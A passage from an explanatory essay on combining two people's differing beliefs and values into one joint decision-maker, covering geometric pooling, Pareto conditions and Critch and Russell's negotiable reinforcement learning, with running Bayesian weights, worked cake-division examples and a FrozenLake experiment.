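| Geometric pool | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% |

Alice is still 90% sure of red and Bob is still 10% sure. The linear pool's probability for red stays at 50%, but the geometric pool's has risen from 50% to 62.5%, because Alice and Bob disagree about the shade and the geometric pool gives little weight to states on which they disagree strongly.

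Dietrich replies that an ideally rational agent would have one fixed list of states, as detailed as possible, and so would never have to choose how to describe them. In practice nobody has such a list. He then argues that linear pooling isn't robust either, because people tend to change their own probabilities when someone points out a distinction they hadn't thought of. This seems right about people, but it doesn't explain why the joint agent should change its mind when Alice and Bob haven't changed theirs.

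The description of the states also affects what happens if only one member gets the news. Suppose Alice hears the beep and Bob doesn't. Her odds on red fall to 9/4 while his stay at 1/9, so the pooled odds are 1/2, a probability of 33%. The joint agent has only partly taken the beep into account. If the list of states also records whether the sensor beeped, Alice gives zero probability to every state without a beep. The geometric pool then assigns zero probability to those states too, and gives red the correct probability of 20%.

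A geometric pool rules out any state that at least one member rules out. This helps if members rule states out only when they have proof, and it solves the urn example as long as the states record the colour of both balls. But a member who is certain without good reason can also veto any state. Members who are nearly certain also have a lot of influence. If Alice were 99.99% sure of red and Bob still 10% sure, an equally weighted geometric pool would give red a probability of 97%, compared with about 55% for the linear pool.

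Finally, a geometric pool can change the probability of an event even when both members agree on it. In the earlier example with three colours, both gave a probability of 60% to "green, or red and heads". Their geometric pool is about 38% red, 43% green and 19% yellow, which makes the event 62% likely. If both members want a prize, the joint agent will prefer winning it when this event happens to having a 61% chance of it, although both members prefer the 61% chance. Changing the weights doesn't help unless one member gets all the weight. Dietrich conjectures that, in general, any continuous rule that satisfies both Bayes' rule and the restricted Pareto condition has to copy one member's beliefs.

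### Pools that benefit every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a different argument for geometric pooling, which they call logarithmic pooling, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They want to know when a neural network can be understood as a group of smaller agents that all gain from acting together. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the agent expects and what it tries to bring about. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. They chose this definition because training pushes a language model to give a high log-probability to its training text.

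A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose one agent assigns 95% probability to an even split of a cake, 4% to Alice getting it all and 1% to Bob getting it all, and a second agent swaps the last two numbers. Their geometric pool with equal weights gives about 96% to the split and 2% to each of the other outcomes. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.224 to −0.207 because the pool gives more probability to the outcome both favour. A linear pool leaves the split at 95% and lowers each agent's expected utility to −0.244.

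Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random. Geometric pools can make every member strictly better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pooled probability is between the members' probabilities, so if both members favour the same outcome, the more confident one is worse off, and if they favour different outcomes, both are worse off. Even with more outcomes, for some groups no choice of weights benefits every member.

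These theorems don't help much with Alice and Bob, because the model can't represent someone who wants something but doesn't expect it. Bob wants the whole cake whatever its colour, and his 10% for red is a belief about the cake, not a goal. It makes sense to ask which distribution an agent would prefer when the distribution describes what the agent will do, as it does for a language model choosing its next word. But beliefs about a cake's colour should depend on the evidence, so the fact that both members would like a pooled distribution to be true is no reason to adopt it.

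### Counting agreement about nearly objective odds

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to decide both what a group values and what it believes. They see no reason why the same conditions should settle both, since the first question is ethical and the second epistemic. They look for a version of the Pareto condition weak enough to constrain only the joint agent's utilities.

They use an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré applied to roulette wheels. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a cake weighs less than a kilogram but disagree about how much. Alice's probability density for a weight of $x$ kilograms is $2x$, so she thinks there is a 75% chance that the cake weighs more than half a kilogram. Bob's is $2(1-x)$, so he thinks the chance is 25%. But they disagree less and less about each successive decimal digit of the weight.

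| Event | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First decimal digit is odd | 55% | 45% |
| Second decimal digit is odd | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Third decimal digit is odd | 50.05% | 49.95% |

The same happens for any two people whose densities are continuous. Both give nearly equal probability to each value of a late enough digit, without having to agree on those probabilities in advance. The economist Mark Machina called this *almost-objective uncertainty*.

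Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto condition only to sequences of options that depend on later and later digits. In the $n$th option of one such sequence, Alice gets the cake if the $n$th digit is odd and Bob gets it otherwise. If every member clearly prefers one such sequence to another in the long run, the joint agent must not clearly prefer the other. Pivato and Tchouante prove that, if there are at least two lotteries that all members rank the same way, this condition holds exactly when the joint agent's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights.

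The proof works because the members' differences in belief disappear in the limit. Everyone's expected utility approaches the value it would have with known odds, so an argument like Harsanyi's applies. For the same reason, the condition doesn't restrict what the joint agent believes about the cake's weight or anything else.

This also keeps accidental agreement from affecting the condition. If Alice secretly learns that the cake weighs more than half a kilogram, she still thinks a sufficiently late digit is about as likely to be odd as even. Private information therefore can't create or destroy agreement about these sequences, although it can create agreement about whether the cake is heavy. The theorem also holds when members have a range of probabilities instead of one, even if they handle their ranges differently. Mongin and Pivato had reached a similar result in 2020 by assuming that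 some sources of uncertainty are objective from the start, and Pivato did so in 2022 by considering only preferences that persist as the members keep learning.

The theorem is enough for the original cake, because with equal weights the joint agent splits it whatever it believes about the colour. But the joint agent needs a probability for red to choose between the red ticket and the 30% ticket, and the theorem doesn't supply one. Pivato and Tchouante's separate condition for beliefs only limits that probability to between 10% and 90%. Alice and Bob would still have to choose a pool, or agree on some other way to form a joint belief.

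### Keeping both members' probabilities

Another approach is not to pool at all. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane study a joint agent that has no complete ranking of its options. It has a fixed set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. From any menu, it may choose any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one pair. They call such options *admissible*.

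Suppose the set contains Alice's pair and Bob's pair. If the menu has only the bet on the cake's colour and the even split, only the bet is admissible, because Alice and Bob both prefer it. In general, the joint agent never picks an option if another on the menu is strictly better for both of them, because the worse option can't be either person's favourite.

But this joint agent is bad at compromise. If every way of dividing the cake is available, Alice and Bob each most want the whole cake, so the only admissible options are giving it all to Alice and giving it all to Bob. The even split and the bet are inadmissible because neither is anyone's first choice, and the joint agent can't rank the two options that remain.

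We could instead average the members' utilities and keep only their probabilities separate. Seidenfeld and colleagues mainly study sets of this kind, in which every pair has the same utility function. With equal weights, this joint agent compromises by splitting the cake, but it refuses the bet both members want.

This version can still respond to the facts in ways that a pool can't. Suppose again that both members want a prize, and that there are three tickets for it. One wins if the cake is red, one wins if it is green, and one has a 60% chance of winning on a spinner. Alice gives the red ticket a 90% chance of winning, and Bob gives the green ticket a 90% chance. Neither member thinks the spinner ticket is best, so it isn't admissible. A joint agent that also accepted every probability between 10% and 90% would allow it, because it is the best ticket if the chance of red is about even.

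These two joint agents would make the same choices between any two of the tickets and differ only when all three are on offer. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that choices from larger menus always distinguish one set of probabilities from another. The joint agent's choices can therefore reveal exactly which opinions it contains, whereas a single pooled probability of 50% could come from many different pairs of members. Yet excluding the spinner ticket seems a mistake if the aim is to find something acceptable to both members, because each thinks that ticket has a 60% chance of winning and the other's favourite only a 10% chance.

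The joint agent keeps both Alice's and Bob's probabilities instead of pooling them, so new evidence causes no conflict between pooling and updating. After the beep, it has Alice's 69% and Bob's 3% for red. It still can't choose between the red ticket and the 30% ticket, since the red ticket is better by Alice's probability and the 30% ticket is better by Bob's. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the 30% ticket if we improved it to 31%, while for the joint agent both tickets would still be admissible.

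A joint agent like this can also harm both its members through a series of permitted choices. Suppose it holds the 30% ticket. It may exchange that ticket for the red one, because the red ticket is better according to Alice's probability. It may then exchange the red ticket for one with a 29% chance, because that ticket is better according to Bob's. Both members consider the final ticket worse than the first.

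It can avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start, which is how Seidenfeld and colleagues mainly set up their decision problems. Ending with the 29% ticket is then inadmissible, because keeping the 30% ticket is better under both probabilities. But keeping the 30% ticket and exchanging it for the red one are both admissible, so Alice and Bob still need a way to choose between them, such as tossing a coin.

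## What policy would two disagreeing agents both accept in advance?

Most of the compromises so far started with what the joint agent should believe. We can instead ask which instructions Alice and Bob would both accept before the robot sees the cake, and let the robot's beliefs follow from the answer. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) took this approach, and Critch and Russell restated the result. The resulting robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob. As it observes the world, it gives more priority to whichever of them predicted its observations better.

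Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had jointly owned AI systems in mind. Two nations that can't agree on what a shared system should do may each race to build their own. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the result, suggests that formal methods for resolving disagreements could yield policies that each side prefers to racing. Critch and Russell add more ordinary cases, such as an office assistant controlled by a team. The theorem applies to anything that follows a policy, including a corporation.

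### Judging a policy before it starts

The robot may now act many times in a row. It remembers all its past observations and actions, and for each possible history of these, its policy gives a probability for each possible next action.

Each member has a model of the robot's situation, which Critch writes as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The model lists the possible states of the world and gives probabilities for how the robot's actions change them and for what the robot observes in each. It also includes the member's utility function, which applies to the whole course of events and need not be a sum of rewards at each step. The two models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, but they can differ in everything else, including which states of the world are possible.

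Alice can therefore use her own model to calculate her expected utility, $E_A[U_A;\pi]$, for any policy $\pi$ before the robot starts. Bob can likewise calculate $E_B[U_B;\pi]$ using his. Alice and Bob want a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy gives one of them higher expected utility without giving the other less.

Critch assumes that both members know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs any further in response to the other's. He calls this assumption critical. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence rather than bet against it. Alice and Bob satisfy the assumption by stipulation.

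### Why a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum

Suppose the robot can draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose between two policies, one of which it then follows to the end. If it chooses $\pi$ with probability $t$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, Alice's expected utility is

$$t\,E_A[U_A;\pi] + (1-t)\,E_A[U_A;\pi'],$$

and Bob's has the same form, with the same $t$.

As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The cake example has nine policies that involve no randomness, because the robot has three choices for each of two colours. Always splitting the cake is at (20, 20), and the bet on the colour is at (27, 27). By choosing between two policies at random, the robot can reach any point on the line segment between them, so the attainable points form a convex polygon.

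A Pareto-optimal policy must be on the upper-right boundary of this figure. Because the figure is convex, we can lay a ruler against any point on that boundary so that the whole figure is on one side of it. The slope of the ruler gives two weights, neither of them negative, which we can rescale to add up to one. No attainable point has a higher weighted sum than the point the ruler touches, so the policy at that point maximises

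$$w_A\,E_A[U_A;\pi] + w_B\,E_B[U_B;\pi].$$

This is the ex ante sum from the background section, but it follows here from weaker premises. Critch assumes only that the policy is Pareto-optimal and that the robot can mix policies, whereas Harsanyi had to assume that the joint agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose someone who shares Diamond's concern for fairness has the robot choose the policy with the highest *product* of expected utilities. It chooses the bet, whose product is 27 × 27 = 729, and the bet also maximises the sum with equal weights. The theorem therefore applies to this robot too, although describing its choice in the next problem might require different weights.

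### A coin that decides whose model is true

The weighted sum ranks whole policies. To find out what the robot should do after a particular observation, Critch introduces an imaginary coin.

Suppose someone tosses a hidden coin before anything else happens, and it lands on Alice's side with probability $w_A$. If it does, the world works exactly as Alice believes and only her utility function counts. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and only his counts. The robot never sees the coin, so its expected utility from a policy is Alice's expected utility times $w_A$ plus Bob's times $w_B$, which is the sum we already had. Choosing a Pareto-optimal policy for two people is therefore the same problem as choosing the best policy for one agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.

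The mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to solve problems of this second kind. We start with the last decision and work backwards, choosing at each point the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent will do later. The agent's observations matter because they are evidence about the coin. A red cake is nine times as likely if the coin landed on Alice's side, so an agent that began with even odds and sees a red cake will be 90% sure the coin landed on her side.

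In general, let $o_{\le i}$ be the observations up to step $i$ and $a_{<i}$ the actions before it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is now

$$r_A = \frac{w_A\,p_A(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{w_A\,p_A(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) + w_B\,p_B(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}.$$

This is Alice's running weight, and Bob's is $r_B = 1 - r_A$. The "do" means we calculate how likely the observations are if the robot takes those actions, whatever its reason for taking them. Alice and Bob both know the policy, so they give each of the robot's choices the same probability. This common factor cancels, so the choices are not evidence about the coin.

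The robot then chooses the action $\alpha$, or a lottery over actions, that maximises

$$w_A\,p_A(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\,E_A[U_A\mid h_i,\alpha] + w_B\,p_B(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\,E_B[U_B\mid h_i,\alpha].$$

Here $h_i$ is everything the robot has seen and done, and both expectations assume that it will follow the same rule later. When at least one running weight is defined, we can divide by the denominator of the previous formula and write the same rule as maximising $r_A\,E_A[U_A\mid h_i,\alpha] + r_B\,E_B[U_B\mid h_i,\alpha]$. Critch and Russell's theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it satisfies this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights. (Weights of zero are a complication, discussed below.)

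We can also derive the result without the coin. Alice's expected utility has one term for red cakes and one for green. The red term includes her probability of red, so in the weighted sum of both agents' expected utilities, her utility from a red cake is multiplied by $w_A \times 0.9$. Bob's is multiplied by $w_B \times 0.1$. Once the robot sees a red cake, only these two terms affect its choice, so it uses the starting weights, each multiplied by that agent's probability of red.

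For example, the colour sensor from the previous section beeps with probability 0.2 if the cake is red and 0.8 if it is green, so Alice expects a beep with probability 0.26 and Bob with probability 0.74. If they start with equal weights, a beep lowers Alice's running weight to 0.26. A robot that has to divide the cake at this point gives it all to Bob, which is worth 0.74 × 30 = 22.2 in the weighted sum, compared with 20 for a split. If the sensor does not beep, Alice gets the whole cake. Before the sensor is read, Alice and Bob each value this policy at 22.2, so both would rather bet on the sensor than split the cake.

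If the robot can wait until it sees the cake, and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's running weight rises from 0.26 to 0.9, the same as it would have been without the sensor. The beep has no lasting effect because Alice and Bob agree about how the sensor works.

If both members have the same utility function, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is the expected utility under a linear pool of their beliefs. The theorem's robot then behaves like an agent that pools its members' beliefs once, at the start, and updates by Bayes' rule from then on. This is why 0.26 and 0.74 appeared earlier as the weights that make averaging the members' updated beliefs agree with Bayes' rule.

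Critch warns that the coin is a fiction. It ties a question of fact to a question of value, as if Alice's success at predicting colours showed that she ought to get the cake. Neither member believes this. But he speculates that a person who approximately followed such a policy for a mixture of outlooks might feel, as the weights shifted, that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

### The cake with fixed and running weights

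A simpler design would keep the weights fixed. The robot would look at the cake, update each member's expected utilities, and maximise their sum with weight $r$ on Alice's and $1-r$ on Bob's. Critch and Russell prove that no such robot can give both members the 27 they expect from the bet.

Once the robot has seen the cake, it faces the same choice as when Alice and Bob shared beliefs, whatever the cake's colour. It splits the cake if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if $r$ is above 2/3, and gives it all to Bob if $r$ is below 1/3.

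The colour can affect the robot's choice only at a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot could use it to break a tie. At 2/3, for example, the robot could give Alice all of a red cake and split a green one, for an expected utility of 29 for Alice and 18 for Bob. But it would never give Bob the whole green cake. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one member with an expected utility below 27.

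With running weights, the same thresholds apply to a number that depends on the colour. If Alice's starting weight is $w$, her running weight is

$$\frac{9w}{1+8w}\ \text{ after red}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w}{9-8w}\ \text{ after green}.$$

The robot carries out the bet if her running weight is at least 2/3 after red and at most 1/3 after green. Both conditions hold when her starting weight $w$ is between 2/11 and 9/11.

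| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

These five policies are the corners of the upper-right boundary. At a weight where two rows meet, the robot is indifferent between the two policies and any mixture of them. Splitting every cake doesn't appear in the table because the bet is better for both members. The bet is optimal even for quite unequal starting weights. If Alice starts with 0.8, for example, Bob still gets the whole cake when it is green. In the last row, a green cake still lowers Alice's running weight, but not by enough to change the decision.

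Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone who holds the stakes in a bet. Suppose Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any other decision on his birth year, but it matters to the person holding the money, who has to pay the winner. In Critch's reading of the theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy settles a bet on each observation so that no further bet remains that both members would want it to settle. Critch and Russell expect the same of contracts between parties with different forecasts, and suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could help the parties agree.

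### When a weight is zero

The theorem allows a starting weight to be zero, but a policy that maximises the weighted sum may then be wasteful. Suppose the robot also has an apple, which Bob would like and Alice doesn't care about. If all the weight is on Alice, the robot maximises the sum whether it gives Bob the apple or throws it away, even though giving it to Bob would help him without making Alice worse off.

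Whether the wasteful policy is Pareto-optimal depends on the definition. In Critch's first version, a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another is strictly better for *both* members, so the wasteful policy qualifies and the theorem is correct as stated. Critch and Russell use the stronger definition, which also excludes a policy if another is better for one member and no worse for the other. The wasteful policy satisfies their formula but isn't Pareto-optimal under this definition.

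Requiring both starting weights to be positive fixes this problem. *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (2021) gives the same condition for dividing financial risks, where maximising a weighted sum guarantees Pareto optimality if every weight is strictly positive. This requirement doesn't exclude any policy that is Pareto-optimal in the stronger sense, because the figure of attainable points has straight edges and a finite number of corners. Even the policy of giving Alice every cake maximises the sum at a weight of 0.97.

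A running weight can also reach zero when both starting weights are positive. Suppose Alice is certain that the cake will be red, and it turns out to be green. Her running weight is now zero, so the robot could throw away something that only she wants. This policy is Pareto-optimal even by the stronger definition, because Alice thought a green cake was impossible and the waste therefore doesn't lower her expected utility in advance. She would surely object when it happened. A sensible robot would need an extra instruction, such as breaking ties in favor of whichever member has no weight left. If both members thought the observation was impossible, the formula doesn't restrict what the robot does.

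### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that follows the rule (*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, 2018). They used FrozenLake, a small simulated world where an agent moves across a grid of ice. They added a second goal, so that each member wanted the agent to reach a different square.

Alice and Bob can stand in for the two members. Alice wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that the ice isn't slippery, so that every move succeeds. Bob wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 20% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent always sees where it is and is uncertain only about the imaginary coin. Desai and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy for 331 possible values of that uncertainty.

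Desai and colleagues first ran the agent on ice that wasn't slippery. It headed for Bob's goal, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards Alice's. Each successful move multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight multiply them by about six. The researchers don't state the starting weights for this run. If the starting weights were equal, Alice's running weight would have been about 0.86 when the agent turned.

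They then ran the same policy on slippery ice. The agent slipped on its first move, which Alice had considered impossible. Her running weight fell to zero, and the agent went to Bob's goal.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing member would have expected from the agent at each point in a run. From each position, they simulated the agent 100 times in the world that the losing member believed in and averaged the rewards. When the ice wasn't slippery, Bob's expected reward stayed high until the ninth frame and then dropped sharply. When it was slippery, Alice's dropped after the first move. They measured this because a member who no longer expects anything from the agent may want to end the arrangement.

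The experiment illustrates the rule but is weak evidence that anyone should use it. The theorem implies that the agent had to switch between goals at some point if the planning algorithm worked. Desai and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one that used fixed weights, so their results don't measure how much either member gains.

Reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) raised similar concerns in comments published by NIPS, which accepted the paper. One reviewer wanted more experiments, including some in which the agent can't see the full state of the world, since the theory is about that situation. Another pointed out that the agent has the members' models from the start and doesn't learn from rewards, so the method is planning under uncertainty, not reinforcement learning. Two reviewers questioned whether real parties could state their beliefs precisely enough.

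One of them also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. This objection is good against some choices of weights but weaker against the theorem. If an arrangement isn't Pareto-optimal, then judging by their own beliefs at the time, at least one member prefers some other arrangement and neither opposes it. The bet is also symmetrical in advance, with 27 for each member. It looks unfair only after the robot has seen the cake, when one of them gets nothing.

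### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

Critch and Russell's robot satisfies strong Pareto when both starting weights are positive. Mongin proved that no joint agent meeting his other assumptions can do this for members like Alice and Bob, so the robot must break one of those assumptions.

This policy violates the assumption of state-independent utility. The robot prefers to give the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green. A single utility function for who gets the cake would have to rank "Alice gets it" both above and below "Bob gets it". No choice of probabilities can fix this, because the robot has already seen the colour when it decides.

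With equal starting weights, this is the same joint agent discussed under state-dependent utility. After it sees a red cake, its running weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make the three divisions worth 27, 20 and 3, twice the values in the earlier table. Critch and Russell also describe how such an agent acts as it makes observations.

The imaginary coin gives the robot a single probability function and a single utility function, but it does not avoid Mongin's theorem, because the utility function depends on how the coin landed as well as on who gets the cake. If we count the coin as part of the state, the robot's utility is still state-dependent. If we count it as part of the outcome, the robot's preferences depend on a toss that never happened and are no longer preferences over the original outcomes.

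The robot with running weights gives up state-independent utility but stays consistent over time. It updates its probability for the coin by Bayes' rule, so the action it prefers after an observation is the one it planned to take. The fixed-weight robot isn't consistent in this way. With equal weights, it would choose the bet if it ranked whole policies in advance by the members' expected utilities, but it would split the cake once it saw the colour. The robot with running weights keeps to its plan, though someone who saw only the divisions might think it had changed its values partway through.

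None of this answers Mongin's complaint about spurious unanimity, because the theorem takes it for granted that the members' agreement about a policy counts.

If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would give every sequence of observations the same probability, so that probability would cancel out of the formula and the running weights would stay at their starting values. The robot would then maximise the expected value of $w_A U_A + w_B U_B$ under their shared beliefs, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights would also stay fixed if Alice and Bob disagreed only about things that had no effect on the robot's observations. But the robot would still use Alice's beliefs to calculate her expected utility and Bob's to calculate his.

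### What economists already knew

Economists who study insurance had found the main ingredients of the theorem half a century before Critch and Russell, who don't mention this work. Ogaku (2025) recounts the history in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*. In 1962, Karl Borch characterised the Pareto-optimal agreements between insurers who share their losses, using a utility function and a positive weight for each insurer. In 1968, Robert Wilson studied *syndicates*, groups that take risks together and divide the proceeds, and allowed their members to assign different probabilities to events.

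When two members of a syndicate divide money, and each receives something, Borch's condition for an optimal division in state $s$ is

$$w_A\,p_A(s)\,U_A'(z_A) = w_B\,p_B(s)\,U_B'(z_B).$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the members' shares, and $U_A'(z_A)$ is the utility Alice would gain, per unit of money, from a small increase in her share. Each side contains a member's starting weight multiplied by that member's probability for what happened. These products also determine the running weights in Critch's formula.

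Suppose Alice and Bob are sharing €100, which can be split in any proportion, instead of the uncut cake, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they receive. An extra euro is then worth $1/z$ to someone who has $z$ euros, so with equal starting weights their shares are proportional to the probabilities they gave to the cake's actual colour. Alice gets €90 if the cake is red and €10 if it is green, and Bob gets the rest. Each member's share of the money equals their running weight.

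Wilson wanted to know when such a group behaves like a single person with one utility function and one probability function. The group in this example does, if we look only at the total it receives. If it always divides the proceeds optimally, it will choose between projects whose payoffs depend on the colour of the cake just as a single investor would who had logarithmic utility and thought red and green equally likely. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, work through a similar case with a continuous range of states. They also show that the result can fail when one member has logarithmic utility and the other's utility is the square root of the amount, so that no single utility function for money and single set of probabilities together reproduce the group's choices.

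The logarithmic example doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, because the single investor has preferences about the total, not about how it is divided. If those preferences also covered the division, they would again have to favour Alice when the cake is red and Bob when it is green.

*The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) shows that a group with different beliefs can act as one person in this way if, in every state, each member's share is a linear function of the total. The paper also corrects Wilson's claim that this condition is always necessary. It is necessary if the group must be able to act as one person whatever its members believe.

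*A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) gave an early result about decisions over time. It derived a sequence of dividend payments for a syndicate in a special case, and gave formulas for combining the members' attitudes to risk and their probabilities into those of one individual. Critch and Russell's theorem is more general because it covers any finite sequence of observations and actions, including actions that affect what the robot will see next. It also contributes the step-by-step rule, with weights that follow Bayes' rule. Critch and Russell call the mathematics unsophisticated, and take this as a sign that there may be more easy results to find.

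## Who gains control as the evidence comes in?

The running weights are easiest to follow over time if we write them as odds. The odds in Alice's favour are her running weight divided by Bob's. With each new observation $o_i$, the robot multiplies these odds by the probability Alice gave to it and divides by the probability Bob gave to it:

$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\frac{p_A(o_1)}{p_B(o_1)}\times\frac{p_A(o_2\mid o_1)}{p_B(o_2\mid o_1)}\times\cdots$$

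Each prediction takes account of everything the robot has already seen and done.

Suppose a new cake arrives every day, and the robot looks at it before dividing it. Alice now thinks that each cake has an 80% chance of being red, Bob thinks the chance is 60%, and both are certain that each day's colour is independent of the others. A red cake multiplies Alice's odds by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. A green cake multiplies them by 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. Suppose also that Alice is right about the 80%.

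### How fast the weights move

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A red cake adds 0.288 to the log of Alice's odds and a green one subtracts 0.693. The average change per cake is therefore

$$0.8\times 0.288 - 0.2\times 0.693 \approx 0.092.$$

Over 50 cakes this comes to about 4.6, so Alice's odds typically grow by a factor of about 97. They grow by exactly this factor if 40 of the 50 cakes are red. The table shows Bob's running weight when four-fifths of the cakes so far have been red.

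| Cakes seen | Bob started with 0.5 | Bob started with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 59% |
| 50 | 1% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A large starting weight only delays Bob's decline. Starting with 0.9 instead of 0.5 gives him nine times the odds, and Alice makes that up in about 24 cakes. Luck matters more over short periods. If they start with equal weights, Bob still has a 6% chance of being ahead after 50 cakes, which happens if 35 or fewer are red.

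The same calculation works for any predictions. Let $q(o)$ be the true probability of each possible observation. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a member's probabilities $p$ from the truth is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_o q(o)\,\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}.$$

It is zero if the member's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the member rules out something that can happen. The expected change in the log of Alice's odds is

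$$\sum_o q(o)\,\ln\frac{p_A(o)}{p_B(o)} = D(q\,\|\,p_B) - D(q\,\|\,p_A),$$

because the terms in $\ln q(o)$ cancel. In the example, Alice's divergence is 0 and Bob's is 0.092. If the difference stays the same from one cake to the next, the log odds grow roughly in proportion to the number of cakes, so the odds themselves grow exponentially.

Alice gains control even if she is wrong, as long as Bob is further from the truth. If the true chance of red were 70% and Bob said 50%, Alice's divergence would be 0.028 and Bob's 0.082. Her odds would grow by a factor of about 15 over 50 cakes.

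"Further" here means a larger divergence, which isn't always a larger error in percentage points. If the true chance is 90%, someone who says 99% is off by 9 points and has a divergence of 0.144. Someone who says 80% is off by 10 points but has a divergence of only 0.037, so they gain weight. The overconfident forecaster loses a little less on each red cake but far more on each green one.

### Ties and slow learners

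If both members' divergences are equal, the log odds don't tend to move either way, but the weights still don't stay balanced. Suppose Alice and Bob go back to 90% and 10% for every cake, and the true chance is 50%. Alice's odds are then 9 raised to the power of d, where d is the number of red cakes minus the number of green ones. If there are two more red cakes than green, her odds are 81 to 1. After 100 cakes, a gap of around ten either way is typical, so the robot acts almost entirely for one member.

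Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, prove a corresponding result for traders whose wealth shifts in the same way. When several traders are tied for closest to the truth, each one's share of wealth repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%. Market prices therefore keep returning to each trader's mistaken beliefs and may rarely be close to correct.

So far each member has been certain of one figure. Suppose Bob instead starts out thinking every possible chance of red is equally plausible, and learns from the cakes. If 40 of the first 50 are red, Alice's odds grow by a factor of about 7, much less than the factor of 97 when Bob was certain. If 800 of the first 1,000 are red, they grow by a factor of about 32. By then Bob gives the next cake a 79.9% chance of being red, almost the same as Alice, but if they started with equal weights, he has only 3% of the control.

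Bob doesn't regain the weight he lost while he was learning. Once the two members make the same predictions, each new observation multiplies the odds by 1, so the weights don't change. Blume and Easley show that traders who have more unknown quantities to estimate eventually lose everything to traders with fewer, even if both groups learn the truth. This happens slowly, because the odds against them grow only as a power of the number of observations, by roughly a factor of the square root of that number for each additional unknown.

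### What a small weight costs

How much Bob suffers from a small weight depends on what the robot is dividing. Suppose each member's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each day's cake. Once Alice's running weight passes 2/3, the robot gives her the whole cake. A weight of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, which she reaches from an equal start after three red cakes in a row, or after about eight cakes at her average rate of gain. Bob therefore gets nothing whether his weight is 30% or 1%.

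The decline is smoother if the robot divides €100 a day and each member's daily utility is the logarithm of their share. Each member's share of the money then equals their running weight, as in the earlier syndicate example. After 50 typical days, Bob gets about €1 if he started with a weight of 0.5, and about €8 if he started with 0.9.

Greater risk aversion makes the shares more equal. If each member's utility is minus one divided by the amount they receive, the ratio of their shares is the square root of the ratio of their weights. At odds of 97 to 1, Bob then receives about €9. His share still tends to zero, but at half the exponential rate.

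### Why both members expect to gain

Bob accepts the rule because, by his own prior, he expects his weight to rise or stay the same. To prove this, let

$$m(o) = w_A\,p_A(o) + w_B\,p_B(o)$$

be the linear pool of the members' predictions, with their current weights. Bob's weight after observing $o$ will be $w_B\,p_B(o)/m(o)$. Averaging this under his own probabilities gives

$$\sum_o p_B(o)\,\frac{w_B\,p_B(o)}{m(o)} = w_B\sum_o m(o)\left(\frac{p_B(o)}{m(o)}\right)^2.$$

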